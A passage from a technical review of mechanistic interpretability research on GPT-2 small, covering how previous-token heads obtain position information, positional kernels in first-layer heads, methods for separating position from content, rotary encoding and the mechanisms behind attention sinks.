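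One test prompt asked the model to repeat strings exactly, gave more than ten worked examples, and then asked it to repeat "apple orange". The model put more than 99% of its probability on "apple" or a variant of it as the next word. When Yedidia swapped the two words in the request, the model put more than 99% on "orange". Both results held with the averaged vectors, even though the two words could then have the same position vector. The attention maps of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also barely changed.

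Some heads do depend on the exact vectors. Replying to a reader, Yedidia reported from a quick look at all the maps that the averaging made little difference to most heads but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7. Both are in the first layer, so their input contains no output from earlier attention heads. *Positional kernels of attention heads* says L0H7 has a local positional pattern, which the position vectors alone can produce.

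L8H11, a later head in GPT-2 small, is not a previous-token head, but it too appears to get its information about position mostly from earlier attention and to make little use of the original position vectors. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found that it was the most important head for completing a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer" with "CEO". It attends to the initial of the word whose letter comes next. When they swapped the position vectors of the first and third initials, the head's attention barely changed. It changed much more when they altered how strongly earlier heads attended from those initials to the first token.

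### Position information from earlier heads

Yedidia next left the position vectors intact and, in layers 0 to 3, set the attention weight on the previous token to zero at every fifth position. This visibly disrupted the attention pattern of L4H11, which had survived the averaging. L4H11 therefore depends on information that earlier heads have moved between positions.

The experiment does not show which earlier heads matter. The blocked layers contain the heads L2H2 and L3H3, which are also previous-token heads, so the intervention removed their output along with any position information from layers 0 and 1.

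The causal mask lets attention restore an order that the averaged vectors no longer contain. Suppose positions 1 to 10 share the vector a, positions 11 to 20 share the vector b, and an early head attends evenly to the current position and all earlier ones. At position 13, three of the 13 vectors are b, or 23%. At position 14, four of the 14 are b, or 29%. The head's output therefore differs between the two positions even though their own vectors are identical.

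Yedidia proposes that early heads with roughly even attention write information about position into the residual stream. He calls the result an extended positional embedding, a position code that differs from the original positional vectors. To measure it, Yedidia gave the model a single token repeated 1,024 times, took the residual stream at some layer and subtracted its average over positions. What remains depends only on position, because the token never changes. The choice of token made almost no difference.

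At layer 2, the extended code is also a helix and lies in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the original code, with angles of only 8 to 10 degrees between the two spaces. But the curves are quite different there, so a researcher who looked for the original vectors in the middle of the network would misread the positions.

The first layer's MLP also changes the code. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, passed each position vector alone through this MLP and added the result to the vector. They compared the sum with the difference that the position vector makes when a real token is present, leaving out attention. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position they tested. But an MLP cannot distinguish two positions that have the same token and the same averaged vector, so the order within a group has to come from attention.

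Adler and colleagues identified five heads that write position information: L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7. The heads' attention is less uniform than Yedidia's account suggests. L1H10 attends widely across the text, L1H2 usually attends to the previous token, and the other three attend mostly to the first token. The first token's value is the same for every query, but the amount of attention these three heads give it changes smoothly with the query's position, so the amount of that value they add to the residual stream carries the position information.

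To test whether later components use this code, Adler and colleagues removed the 20 directions that contain most of it from the outputs of the five heads. The next-token loss rose by 0.0117 nats, equivalent to a drop of about 1% in the probability of the correct token. Removing the same directions from other heads in layer 1 raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, and removing 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011 nats. The original position vectors were still present, so the model must use the rewritten code for something. Attention changed most in layer 2, which contains L2H2.

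This fits Yedidia's account, but it doesn't show that L2H2 uses the code to find the previous token. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028, and fell by 0.006 for tokens that continue a word. Predicting the next piece of a word usually requires the piece before it, so these predictions should have become worse if the early previous-token heads had stopped working. Either those heads still work without this part of the code or other heads compensated for them.

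The two descriptions of the code are also hard to reconcile. Yedidia found the extended helix in nearly the same space as the original, while Adler and colleagues found that the five heads write mostly in new directions, about as strongly as the original code or more strongly. Less than a fifth of the variance in any head's position signal lay in the space of the original vectors. Different inputs may partly explain the disagreement, since Adler and colleagues used ordinary web text and roughly the first 190 positions, whereas Yedidia used repeated tokens and all 1,024.

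### Reading along the tangent

Yedidia's plots of L2H2's scores before the causal mask show that, near the current token, later positions score higher than earlier ones, including future tokens that the mask will exclude. The current token is an exception and scores markedly lower than its neighbours. This pattern differs from what matching would produce, although L2H2 could in principle use the extended code for matching, with a query that points at the previous position on the helix.

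Yedidia's explanation for the rising scores is that the query points along the tangent of the helix, in the direction in which the curve is heading, and not at a point on it. The advantage is clear from the circular part of the helix. Put position j at (r cos θj, r sin θj), where r is the radius and θ is the angle between neighbouring positions. A query of length r that points at position m gives position j the score

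r² cos(θ(j − m))

With two turns over 1,024 positions, θ is about 0.0123 radians. The target then scores only 0.0075% of r² more than its neighbours, because a cosine is almost flat at its peak. If the query instead points along the tangent at the current position i, the score is

r² sin(θ(j − i))

A sine is steepest at zero, so each step near the current position changes the score by about 1.2% of r², roughly 160 times the change from the first step away from a cosine's peak. The larger difference matters because token content and other information add noise along the position directions, and this noise could easily outweigh a tiny difference in score.

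The tangent alone does not select the previous token, because its scores keep rising past it. Two further effects are needed:

1. The tangent gives later positions higher scores.
2. The causal mask removes all tokens after the current one.
3. The head lowers the score of any token whose embedding matches the current token's, which always includes the current token itself.
4. The previous token now has the highest remaining score.

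This example uses invented numbers, with five positions and the query at position 4. Each step forward adds 1 to the score, and a token that matches the query token loses 3. The last column shows the weights when the tokens at positions 3 and 4 are identical.

| Position | Position part | Match part | Score | Weight | Weight if tokens 3 and 4 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8% | 20% |
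| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 22% | 53% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 61% | 7% |
| 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 8% | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | masked | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a match has to be larger than one step, or the current token would still have the highest score. In a longer text, the previous token's share of attention would level off at about 58%, because scores fall with distance and distant tokens add almost nothing. This preference for the previous token is rough, and the real attention maps of L2H2 and L3H3 are messy too.

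When the previous token is the same as the current one, it also loses 3 points, and most of the attention moves to position 2. Yedidia observed that repeated tokens disturb the previous-token pattern in GPT-2, which supports the idea that the head suppresses matching content and does not simply avoid its own position. A head that looks purely positional on most text therefore relies partly on the content–content term of its score. Both parts of this mechanism also appear in smaller models. Liu's two-token model learned to give the current token the lowest score, and the ladder in Mahajne and Moldwin's model combined with the causal mask to favour recent tokens.

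The evidence that the queries follow the tangent is weaker. Scores would also rise near the current token if every query pointed along the axis of the helix. That fixed query would make scores rise steadily through the whole text, whereas the circular part of a tangent query would produce a wave with peaks 128 positions ahead and 384 positions back. On long texts, the axial part of the query would have to keep the earlier peak from attracting attention. Yedidia's argument rests mainly on the pattern close to the diagonal, and neither Adler and colleagues nor Ran-Milo and colleagues tested which direction L2H2's queries follow.

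Another problem is that Yedidia measured the extended code on text made of one repeated token. Every token in that text matches the current one, so the proposed mechanism cannot pick out the previous token. The measurement still shows what position information is available, but on input where the early previous-token heads should fail.

### How L4H11 sharpens the signal

L4H11 has a different score pattern. A bright line runs along the diagonal for the previous token, and the current token's score is not reduced. The head therefore raises the previous token's score directly.

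A head can easily raise or lower the score of the current token, because the query and the key at that position come from the same vector. Raising the score of the previous token requires information that connects the two positions. Yedidia infers that earlier heads supply this information and that L4H11 aggregates their rough signals. He lists L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7 as likely sources, and all six have the dark diagonal that marks a reduced score for the current token.

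The post does not explain how L4H11 combines these signals. One possibility is that the early heads copy information about the previous token to the current position, and L4H11 then uses that information in its query to find the previous token. If the same token also occurred earlier, matching on content alone would find both copies, so L4H11 would also need some positional information to choose the nearer one. Six imperfect heads could give a much more reliable signal than any one of them if they made different mistakes, but they are all weaker on repeated tokens, and so is L4H11.

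Yedidia tested the division of labour by averaging the extended code in groups of ten at two places in the network. Averaging just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's previous-token pattern, while averaging just before L4H11 did little damage. This is the most direct evidence for the account, because it distinguishes a head that needs fine position information from one that can use what earlier heads have already written. It also explains why averaging the original vectors had so little effect, because attention had already restored the fine differences between positions by layer 2.

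The published comparisons are mostly 50-by-50 sections of attention maps from individual prompts. They show large changes clearly, but they don't measure how often the mechanism fails on ordinary text.

### What changes when L4H11 attends elsewhere

Induction heads need information about which token came before each earlier token, and L4H11 could provide it. Yedidia tested the connection with another exact-repetition prompt, using the phrase "ninja turtle pirate". After the model produced "ninja", it predicted "turtle" with 99% probability.

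Yedidia then doubled L4H11's output and edited its attention so that "pirate", instead of "turtle", received the information that "ninja" came before it. The model now gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. An induction head that attends to the token marked as following "ninja" would make this mistake. Because the edit redirected L4H11's attention, the result is more informative than a general drop in performance would be.

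The edit made little difference without the doubling. Yedidia suggests that later components also use the output of the earlier previous-token heads, which still marked "turtle" as the successor of "ninja". The experiment therefore shows that L4H11 can redirect the model's copying when its signal is strong enough, but not that copying normally depends on it. Doubling a head's output may also give later layers activations they rarely receive in ordinary use. Yedidia reports the result for only one prompt.

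The acronym study gives separate evidence that these heads matter in another task. García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the earlier words in a phrase and patched the resulting head outputs into a run on the original phrase. L4H11, L1H0 and L2H2 were among the heads that carried information from one word's initial to the next, and their attention maps showed exact or approximate previous-token patterns. Patching any one of them had little effect. The information was spread over many heads, and the model could also get the previous word's initial from the acronym letters it had already produced.

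## Separating position from content in GPT-2's first layer

The previous-token heads in GPT-2 small's later layers are hard to analyse because earlier heads have mixed position with content. A first-layer head receives only the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, so a researcher can separate their effects almost completely. The main obstacle is layer normalisation, which divides this sum by its length.

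### Splitting the key

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximates each key as a content part plus a position part. Let x_i be the embedding of the token at position i, p_i its position vector and n the position of the current token. With the constants of layer normalisation folded into the key matrix, the true key is

k_i = √768 W_K (x_i + p_i) / |x_i + p_i|

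Gibson replaces it with E_i + P_i, where

E_i = √768 W_K (x_i + p_n) / |x_i + p_n|

P_i = √768 W_K (p_i − p_n) / √(|p_i|² + C²)

E_i is the key that the token would have if it were at the current position, and P_i corrects for its actual position. The constant C is a typical length for a token embedding. GPT-2's token embeddings are nearly perpendicular to its position vectors, with cosine similarities below 0.15, so Pythagoras' theorem gives a fair estimate of the length of their sum.

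The estimate in P_i is still rough, because the true length varies by about 20% either way from token to token. Gibson limits the error by subtracting p_n, which makes P_i zero at the current position and small near it. The approximation is therefore most accurate for nearby tokens, and most first-layer heads give most of their attention to the last 50 tokens.

### A kernel multiplied by content

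With the approximate key, the score of position i is the sum of q · P_i / √d and q · E_i / √d, where q is the current token's query. The softmax exponentiates this sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(s_i) = exp(q · P_i / √d) × exp(q · E_i / √d)

Call the second factor c_i, the content factor. Then apply a softmax to the position scores alone:

π_i = exp(q · P_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · P_j / √d)

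These weights are the positional kernel. Dividing the top and bottom of the full softmax by the sum in this formula gives

a_i = π_i c_i / Σ_j π_j c_j

The head multiplies its positional kernel by the content factors and rescales the result to sum to one. If every token had the same content, the content factors would cancel and the attention weights would equal the kernel.

Here is an example with three positions, in which the third token has a content factor of 6.

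| Position | Kernel | Content factor | Product | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Dividing the products by their sum, 1.5, gives the weights. The third token's content factor of 6, which corresponds to a score advantage of about 1.8, gives it the same weight as the first. The first and second tokens keep the kernel's 2:1 ratio. If the third position had a kernel weight of 0.001, its token would need a content factor of 600, or a score advantage of 6.4, to match the first.

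The query contains both the current token and its position, so the kernel includes the content–position and position–position terms of the score's four-term expansion, and it could in principle change with the current token.

Gibson tested the approximation by comparing true and approximate attention patterns on 100 web texts for six of the twelve first-layer heads. The approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different positions. All six heads spread their attention widely, so the test does not show how well the approximation works for heads that focus on a few nearby tokens.

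### Three kinds of kernel

Gibson found three types of kernel among the twelve heads. Local kernels give the most weight to the nearest tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread attention over a longer stretch, and uniform kernels weight all available positions about equally. The kernels mostly keep their shape as the current position changes, and they depend only weakly on the current token. Gibson therefore describes a head's kernel as broad or narrow without specifying a token. The evidence for this is mainly visual, and the published comparison of the three types uses "the" as the current token.

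An earlier forum post had sorted the same heads by what they appear to do. The table sets its groups beside the kernels.

| Apparent role | Heads | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Joining word pieces and familiar phrases | L0H3, L0H4, L0H7 | Local, mainly the last 5 tokens |
| Summarising the surrounding text | L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9, L0H10 | Slow decay over about 50 tokens |
| Finding copies of the current token | L0H1 | Slow decay |
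| Finding copies of the current token | L0H5 | Close to uniform |
| Unclear | L0H11 | Close to uniform |

Earlier work on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small labelled L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 as duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. L0H1 and L0H10 mostly find nearby copies because their kernels shrink with distance, whereas L0H5 can find copies almost anywhere in the text. The L0H1 and L0H10 kernels are roughly like one that shrinks by a factor of e every 50 tokens, which would give a copy 300 tokens back only 0.3% as much weight as an identical copy 10 tokens back.

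L0H10 also fits two groups. It favours copies of the current token, but it attends fairly evenly to everything else, so it can help summarise the text when there is no copy. Heads with mixed roles may be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), a study of every head in GPT-2 small, estimates that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

A kernel alone doesn't determine a head's role either. L0H1 and L0H9 both have slowly decaying kernels, but their content factors differ, so L0H1 attends almost entirely to duplicates of the current token while L0H9 attends fairly evenly to different tokens.

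### From broad kernels to neurons

The denominator Σ_j π_j c_j is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel. When the kernel is broad, the average covers many tokens, so it should not change much from one passage to another. If the earlier tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of the denominator would be

Var(c) × Σ_(j<n) π_j²

For a kernel that decays by a factor of e every 50 tokens, the squared weights sum to about 0.01, so the denominator's standard deviation is a tenth of a single content factor's. For a kernel spread evenly over five tokens, the ratio is nearly half.

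Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson measured the denominators on real texts, substituting "the" for the current token. The denominators were moderately stable within a text. Across 1,000 texts they clustered around a common value, although those of L0H0, L0H6 and L0H8 varied more than the others. These three heads weight very common words, such as "the" and "of", differently from other words, and the share of common words differs between texts. Computer code produced outliers.

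With a constant denominator, a head's output becomes a weighted sum in which each token contributes a fixed amount. Gibson applied this to the six heads in the summarising group. Their kernels are similar enough to replace with a single median kernel, so their effects on a neuron in the first MLP can be added together:

input to neuron j ≈ Σ_i π_i w_j(x_i)

The number w_j(t) is the amount that token t contributes to neuron j through all six heads. Gibson used these numbers to find neurons that respond to the broader context:

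1. Run the model on one calibration text and record the six denominators, with "the" as the current token at position 512.
2. Use the denominators and the model's weights to compute w_j(t) for every token and neuron.
3. Keep each neuron whose 20th-largest contribution, ignoring sign, is above a threshold. Gibson chose a threshold that kept at least 100 neurons.
4. Read the tokens with the largest positive and negative contributions.

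For neuron 704, the positive list includes "favour", "centre", "programme" and "BBC", and the negative list includes "color", "Center", "program" and "Texas". The neuron appears to separate Commonwealth English from American English. It did not activate on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it from that text alone. The web passages that activate it most are price lists full of pound signs, so a researcher who looked only at those could call it a currency neuron.

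Gibson then tested the approximation on 1,000 web texts. For the median neuron, the predicted and true contributions of the six heads had a correlation of 0.95, and the prediction left about 14% of the variance unexplained. Some errors were systematic. On the Bible, which has an unusual share of common words, the method underestimated the input to a neuron that responds to religious text.

The test covers only what the six heads send to a neuron, not the neuron's full activation or its effect on the model's predictions. That effect can be hard to guess. For example, neurons 704 and 300 both respond to British English, but their outputs point in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel. The neurons' labels are weaker evidence than the correlations, because another language model wrote them from the lists of tokens and was told to leave out neurons whose lists made little sense.

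### Averaging instead of reading weights

Beyond the first layer, the weights no longer give a separate position part. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, estimate one by averaging. They run many sequences through a model, take the residual-stream vector h at position t of sequence c in some layer, and write it as

h_(c,t) = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_(c,t)

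- The global part μ is the average over all sequences and positions.
- The positional part pos_t is the average at position t over all sequences, minus μ.
- The contextual part ctx_c is the average of sequence c over all its positions, minus μ.
- The residual is whatever remains.

Suppose one two-token sequence has the values 1 and 3, and another has the values 5 and 11. The global average is 5. The two positions average 3 and 7, so their positional parts are −2 and 2. The two sequences average 2 and 8, so their contextual parts are −3 and 3. For the last token, the global average and the two parts add up to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Its actual value is 11, so the residual is 1.

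The contextual part is the same for every token in a sequence, so it mostly reflects the topic. Information about individual tokens goes into the residual, which Song and Zhong say is not negligible. When they study attention, they therefore combine the contextual part and the residual into a single non-positional part.

In GPT-2 small, the positional part follows a smooth, often spiral curve through the layers. On web text it occupies only about 11 of the 768 dimensions, averaged over layers. It is nearly perpendicular to the contextual part (their average cosine similarity is 0.05), so a head can read position with little interference from the topic. A similar curve appears even when the input is random tokens. Song and Zhong exclude the first token and the final layer, where the pattern is different.

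The smoothness seems to come from training on language. A small transformer that Song and Zhong trained to add numbers had a jagged positional part. The model was more than 99% accurate on sums like those it had trained on, but averaged less than 20% on shorter ones.

Smoothness may also help explain why so many heads attend locally. If a head's position score is highest at the current token and changes smoothly, nearby tokens also score highly. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the current position had the highest position–position score of all available positions for most queries. These heads do not necessarily match each position with itself, because the causal mask hides later tokens. A head like L2H2, whose position scores keep rising past the current token, would also have its highest available score at the current position.

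Song and Zhong also use their parts to extend the four-term expansion to later layers. In their examples, the position–position term explains attention to neighbouring tokens, while the non-positional term explains how induction heads find the token to copy.

### Where a fixed position part fails

A similar average gives approximate kernels in later layers. Averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts estimates their position part, plus a constant that the softmax cancels. The resulting kernels are local for many heads in layers 2 to 4, including previous-token heads, and nearly uniform for known induction heads in layer 5.

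This method assumes that the average content is the same at every position. The assumption fails at the start of a text, because the first token often has special content and attracts a lot of attention.

A deeper problem is that two tokens at the same position can carry different information about order. Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, gave GPT-2 small a fixed opening followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long. He then used a simple classifier on the residual stream after layer 3, at the end of each word, to predict the word's place among the seven. The classifier could often distinguish, for example, the second word from the third when both ended at the same token position, but it did worse on later words.

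A fixed position part cannot contain this information. If position 23 holds the second word in half of the texts and the third in the other half, pos_23 averages the two cases, and the difference between them goes into the residual. A head that attends to the previous word would then appear to respond to content.

The experiment took an afternoon, and Nanda warns against relying heavily on it. Word number was correlated with token position, the classifier may have detected tokens that begin with a space, and the experiment did not test whether the model uses the information. Gibson suggests that models might also have codes for sentence or paragraph number, which would cause the same problem.

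### What changes with rotary encoding

Position schemes that add a number to the attention score fit the kernel formula more easily than GPT-2's position vectors do. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between tokens. Its kernel is the softmax of these penalties, and layer normalisation does not affect it.

Separating position from content is harder with rotary encoding because it rotates the content itself. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that if the content vectors are zero, there is nothing to rotate. All scores are then equal, and the kernel is uniform over the positions the causal mask allows.

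With real content, a head can favor different distances for different tokens. For example, in a pair of dimensions that rotates by one radian per token, two tokens may have keys that point in opposite directions before the rotation. If one token scores cos Δ at distance Δ, the other scores −cos Δ, so the higher-scoring token changes about every three positions. A single kernel multiplied by one content factor per token cannot produce this pattern, which is why Gibson left rotary models out of the main analysis.

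This link between content and distance may make some tasks harder to learn. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, designed an encoding in which content cannot shift the preferred distance. Models trained to find the character at a given offset from another character in a string reached 95% accuracy with the new encoding and 11% with rotary encoding. The new encoding also has twice as many rotation frequencies, so the link between content and distance may not explain the whole gap.

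Many rotary heads typically favour certain distances. *TriAttention* (2026), a method for reducing the memory that models need for long texts, relies on the finding that a head's queries and keys often cluster around fixed centres before the rotation. Putting the two centres into the rotary formula gives a curve of score against distance, the nearest equivalent of a positional kernel. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of heads had a concentration above 0.95, on a scale where 1 means that all vectors point the same way. In each of three models, the predicted curves had an average correlation above 0.5 with the real scores. This is much weaker than Gibson's result for GPT-2, though the two tests measure different things. Even at a concentration of 0.95, vectors of equal length typically point about 18 degrees away from their centre, so content can still affect the scores.

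The two kinds of model also seem to build previous-token heads differently. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, measured how strongly each head's combined query–key matrix acts like a rotation. The strongest previous-token heads ranked low on this measure in four models without rotary encoding, including GPT-2 small, and high in three models with it. Li concludes that heads in models with learned position vectors can match those vectors much as they match content. A low ranking does not prove that a particular head works this way. L4H11 ranks low, but Yedidia's experiments suggest that it relies on information from earlier heads.

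Rotary models can also develop a position part in the residual stream. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, applied a similar averaging method to a rotary model with 1.1 billion parameters. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position parts, but by layer 7 all positions did. Removing the position part from the queries and keys made attention fall off less with distance, even though the rotation was still in place.

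## Why heads in GPT-2 fall back on the first token

Many heads in GPT-2 small give most of their attention to the first position in a text, whatever token is there. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the sink on 40-token texts, counting only attention from tokens in the second half. In the fourth through eleventh of the model's twelve layers, the first position received 56% of that attention on average. An even spread would have given it about 3.4%.

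In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. These made up 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% in Meta's Llama 3 8B. With random tokens instead of text, the shares were still 70% and 91%, so this attention sink does not depend on the text making sense. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report that 78% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B pass even a threshold of 80%.

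### Why the softmax makes a resting place useful

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Spreading the weight evenly would add an average of unrelated values to the residual stream, while putting it on a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and every other has length 1. If the head puts 95% of its weight on the first token, its output has a length of at most 0.145. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first position is also the only one that every token can attend to under the causal mask.

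*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force softmax attention to form a sink. In the task studied, each sequence begins with a fixed start token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

If a one-layer model gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero, the value matrix has to turn that token's vector into nearly zero. The model then can't recover the token at the trigger, where the output should be an average that includes it. Only the start token can take the weight without causing this problem, so a model with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention there at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees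 only that at least one layer has a sink at one position.

ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task exactly with no attention on the start token. Softmax therefore forces the sink here by requiring the weights to sum to one. The proof does not establish how often language modelling requires this kind of switching, but Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

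### From position vector to high score

GPT-2 adds a bias vector to every query and key. The key bias cancels in the softmax, so only the query bias b_Q matters here. Leaving out the division by √d, it adds this term to the score of position j:

Δ_j = b_Qᵀ W_K x_j

This is the query bias times the projected key, and it is the same for every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that Δ is far larger at the first position than at any other in most heads of the later layers. They trace this to the first position vector, the outlier that Yedidia left out of the helix plots:

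1. The model adds the position vector p_1 to the first token's embedding.
2. The first layer's MLP transforms the position signal into roughly p_1 + MLP(p_1), which Ran-Milo and colleagues call the effective positional encoding. Three of its 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are extremely large, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
3. The residual stream carries these values to later layers.
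4. In each later head, b_Qᵀ W_K is a list of 768 numbers, one for each coordinate's contribution to Δ. These numbers tend to be much larger at the same three coordinates than elsewhere.
5. Large values meet large weights, so Δ_1 is high and every query favours the first position.

If all other tokens had equal scores, the first position would need a score only about 3.9 higher than theirs, after division by √d, to get 56% of the attention among 40 tokens. The hand-written previous-token mask used a larger gap of 10.

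At the first position, the effective encoding closely approximates the position signal that the MLP actually adds, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. When Ran-Milo and colleagues included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median similarity fell to 0.76.

### Removing and moving the sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens: 100 film reviews, 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks. The table gives the average attention to the first position after each change.

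| Change | Attention to first position | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give position 1 the vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Make the same swap with the original position vectors | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Zero the start token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
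| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The changes to the first position's own signal had the largest effect. Swapping the effective encodings reduced the attention it receives to almost exactly what an even spread would give it. To do this, Ran-Milo and colleagues took the first-layer MLP's output at position 1 and replaced the part along the first position's encoding with an equal amount of the second position's. They made the opposite change at position 2. They report that the sink moves with the signal, and that swaps with other positions give similar results. The figure in the table measures only how much attention the first position loses.

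Three of the tests rule out other explanations. The sink does not depend on which token comes first, because zeroing the token's embedding hardly changed it. It also does not depend on the original position vector's direction in the MLP's output, although the swap that tested this may have been small, since it moved only as much of that direction as the output contained. Zeroing random key weights did nothing, so the effect of the three large coordinates is specific to them.

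The query bias explains only part of the sink, because the first position still received about seven times its even share of attention without it. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not identify the other contributors, but they cite an earlier analysis by Jack Dial in which GPT-2's queries tended to match the key weights for one of the large coordinates. That match would raise the first position's score even without a bias. The tests that skip every MLP or remove every position vector are harder to interpret, because they change the input to the whole network.

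The averages combine prose, mathematics and code. The baseline's standard deviation across texts, calculated from the reported standard errors, was only about 0.035, so the sink must be about equally strong in all three.

### Other routes to a sink

Many current models have sinks despite having no query bias or added position vectors. Gu and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how they encode position. The share of heads with a sink was 33% with learned position vectors, 18% with rotary encoding and 20% with no explicit encoding. Sinks can also form without MLPs. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models and found sinks in 74% of heads when they replaced every MLP with attention, compared with 46% in the standard design.

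Texts made of one repeated token distinguish GPT-2's mechanism from that of the other models. On such texts, GPT-2 XL kept its sink in 62% of heads, while Llama and Mistral models lost theirs completely. GPT-2 can keep its sink because its position vectors still mark the first position. In the other models, attention averages identical values, which gives the same value, so every position ends up with the same residual-stream vector.

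On normal text, the first token differs from the others because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Sun and colleagues traced the effects of this in Llama and Qwen models. With no other tokens to mix in, the first layers apply a fixed transformation to any first token, which turns its vector towards a particular direction. An early MLP strongly amplifies vectors that point this way, producing huge values in a few coordinates. Normalisation then divides by a length that depends almost entirely on those coordinates, so the result is nearly the same whichever token comes first. The first key is therefore almost constant, and many heads have queries that match it. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced the huge values when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere.

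Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the first step in five rotary models. Rotating the first key as if it were at a random later position did not substantially weaken the sink in any of them. But when they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, a sink formed there. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

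Mistral's sink depends more on the start token itself. When Kiya and colleagues moved that token to position 16, 64% of heads had a sink there, and the share with a sink at the first position fell from 98% to 17%. In two Llama models, a strong sink appeared at the new position, but the first position kept most of its own. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the sink hardly changes when the start token's embedding is set to zero.

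Why self-attention alone should trigger the amplifier is less settled. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging over several tokens reduces the variance of the result, but the first token has no earlier tokens to average over. When they scaled up the difference between the eleventh token's attention output and the average value vector in Llama 2 7B, a sink formed at that token. Scaling up the whole output by the same factor did not produce a sink, which supports their explanation over one based on size alone.

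Sinks do not require the huge values either. Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step to each block, which cut the largest values from 3,818 to 520 but left the share of sink heads almost unchanged, at 45%. With a different replacement for normalisation, the largest value was only 153 and the share of sink heads rose to 61%. Sinks can therefore form in several ways, even within one family of architectures, and a fix aimed at GPT-2's query bias would not apply to a model without a query bias.

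### Are sinks useful or a side effect?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and over many layers or long texts the tokens' vectors can become too similar. A head that attends to the first token adds little to this mixing. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change affected other tokens' vectors much more if they had also removed the start token. Sinks were also more common in larger Llama 3.1 models, with 46% of heads above the 80% threshold in the 8B model and 73% in the 70B.

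Removing a sink from a trained model can greatly increase its loss. Barbero and colleagues found that leaving out the start token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in a small model that always had that token first during training. This shows that the model had come to rely on the token, but another model could have learned to do without it. A model trained without a fixed start token formed its sink at whichever token came first and had a loss of 2.70.

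The strongest evidence that sinks are dispensable comes from models with another way to turn a head off. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the loss was practically the same. Sun and colleagues instead multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's vector, which cut the share of sink heads from 46% to 6% without changing perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* had already reported sink-free models after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gate, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026).

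These results fit Ran-Milo's proof, which applies only to attention whose weights must sum to at least some minimum. A softmax head often needs a way to contribute nothing, and attending to the first token provides one when the architecture has no other.

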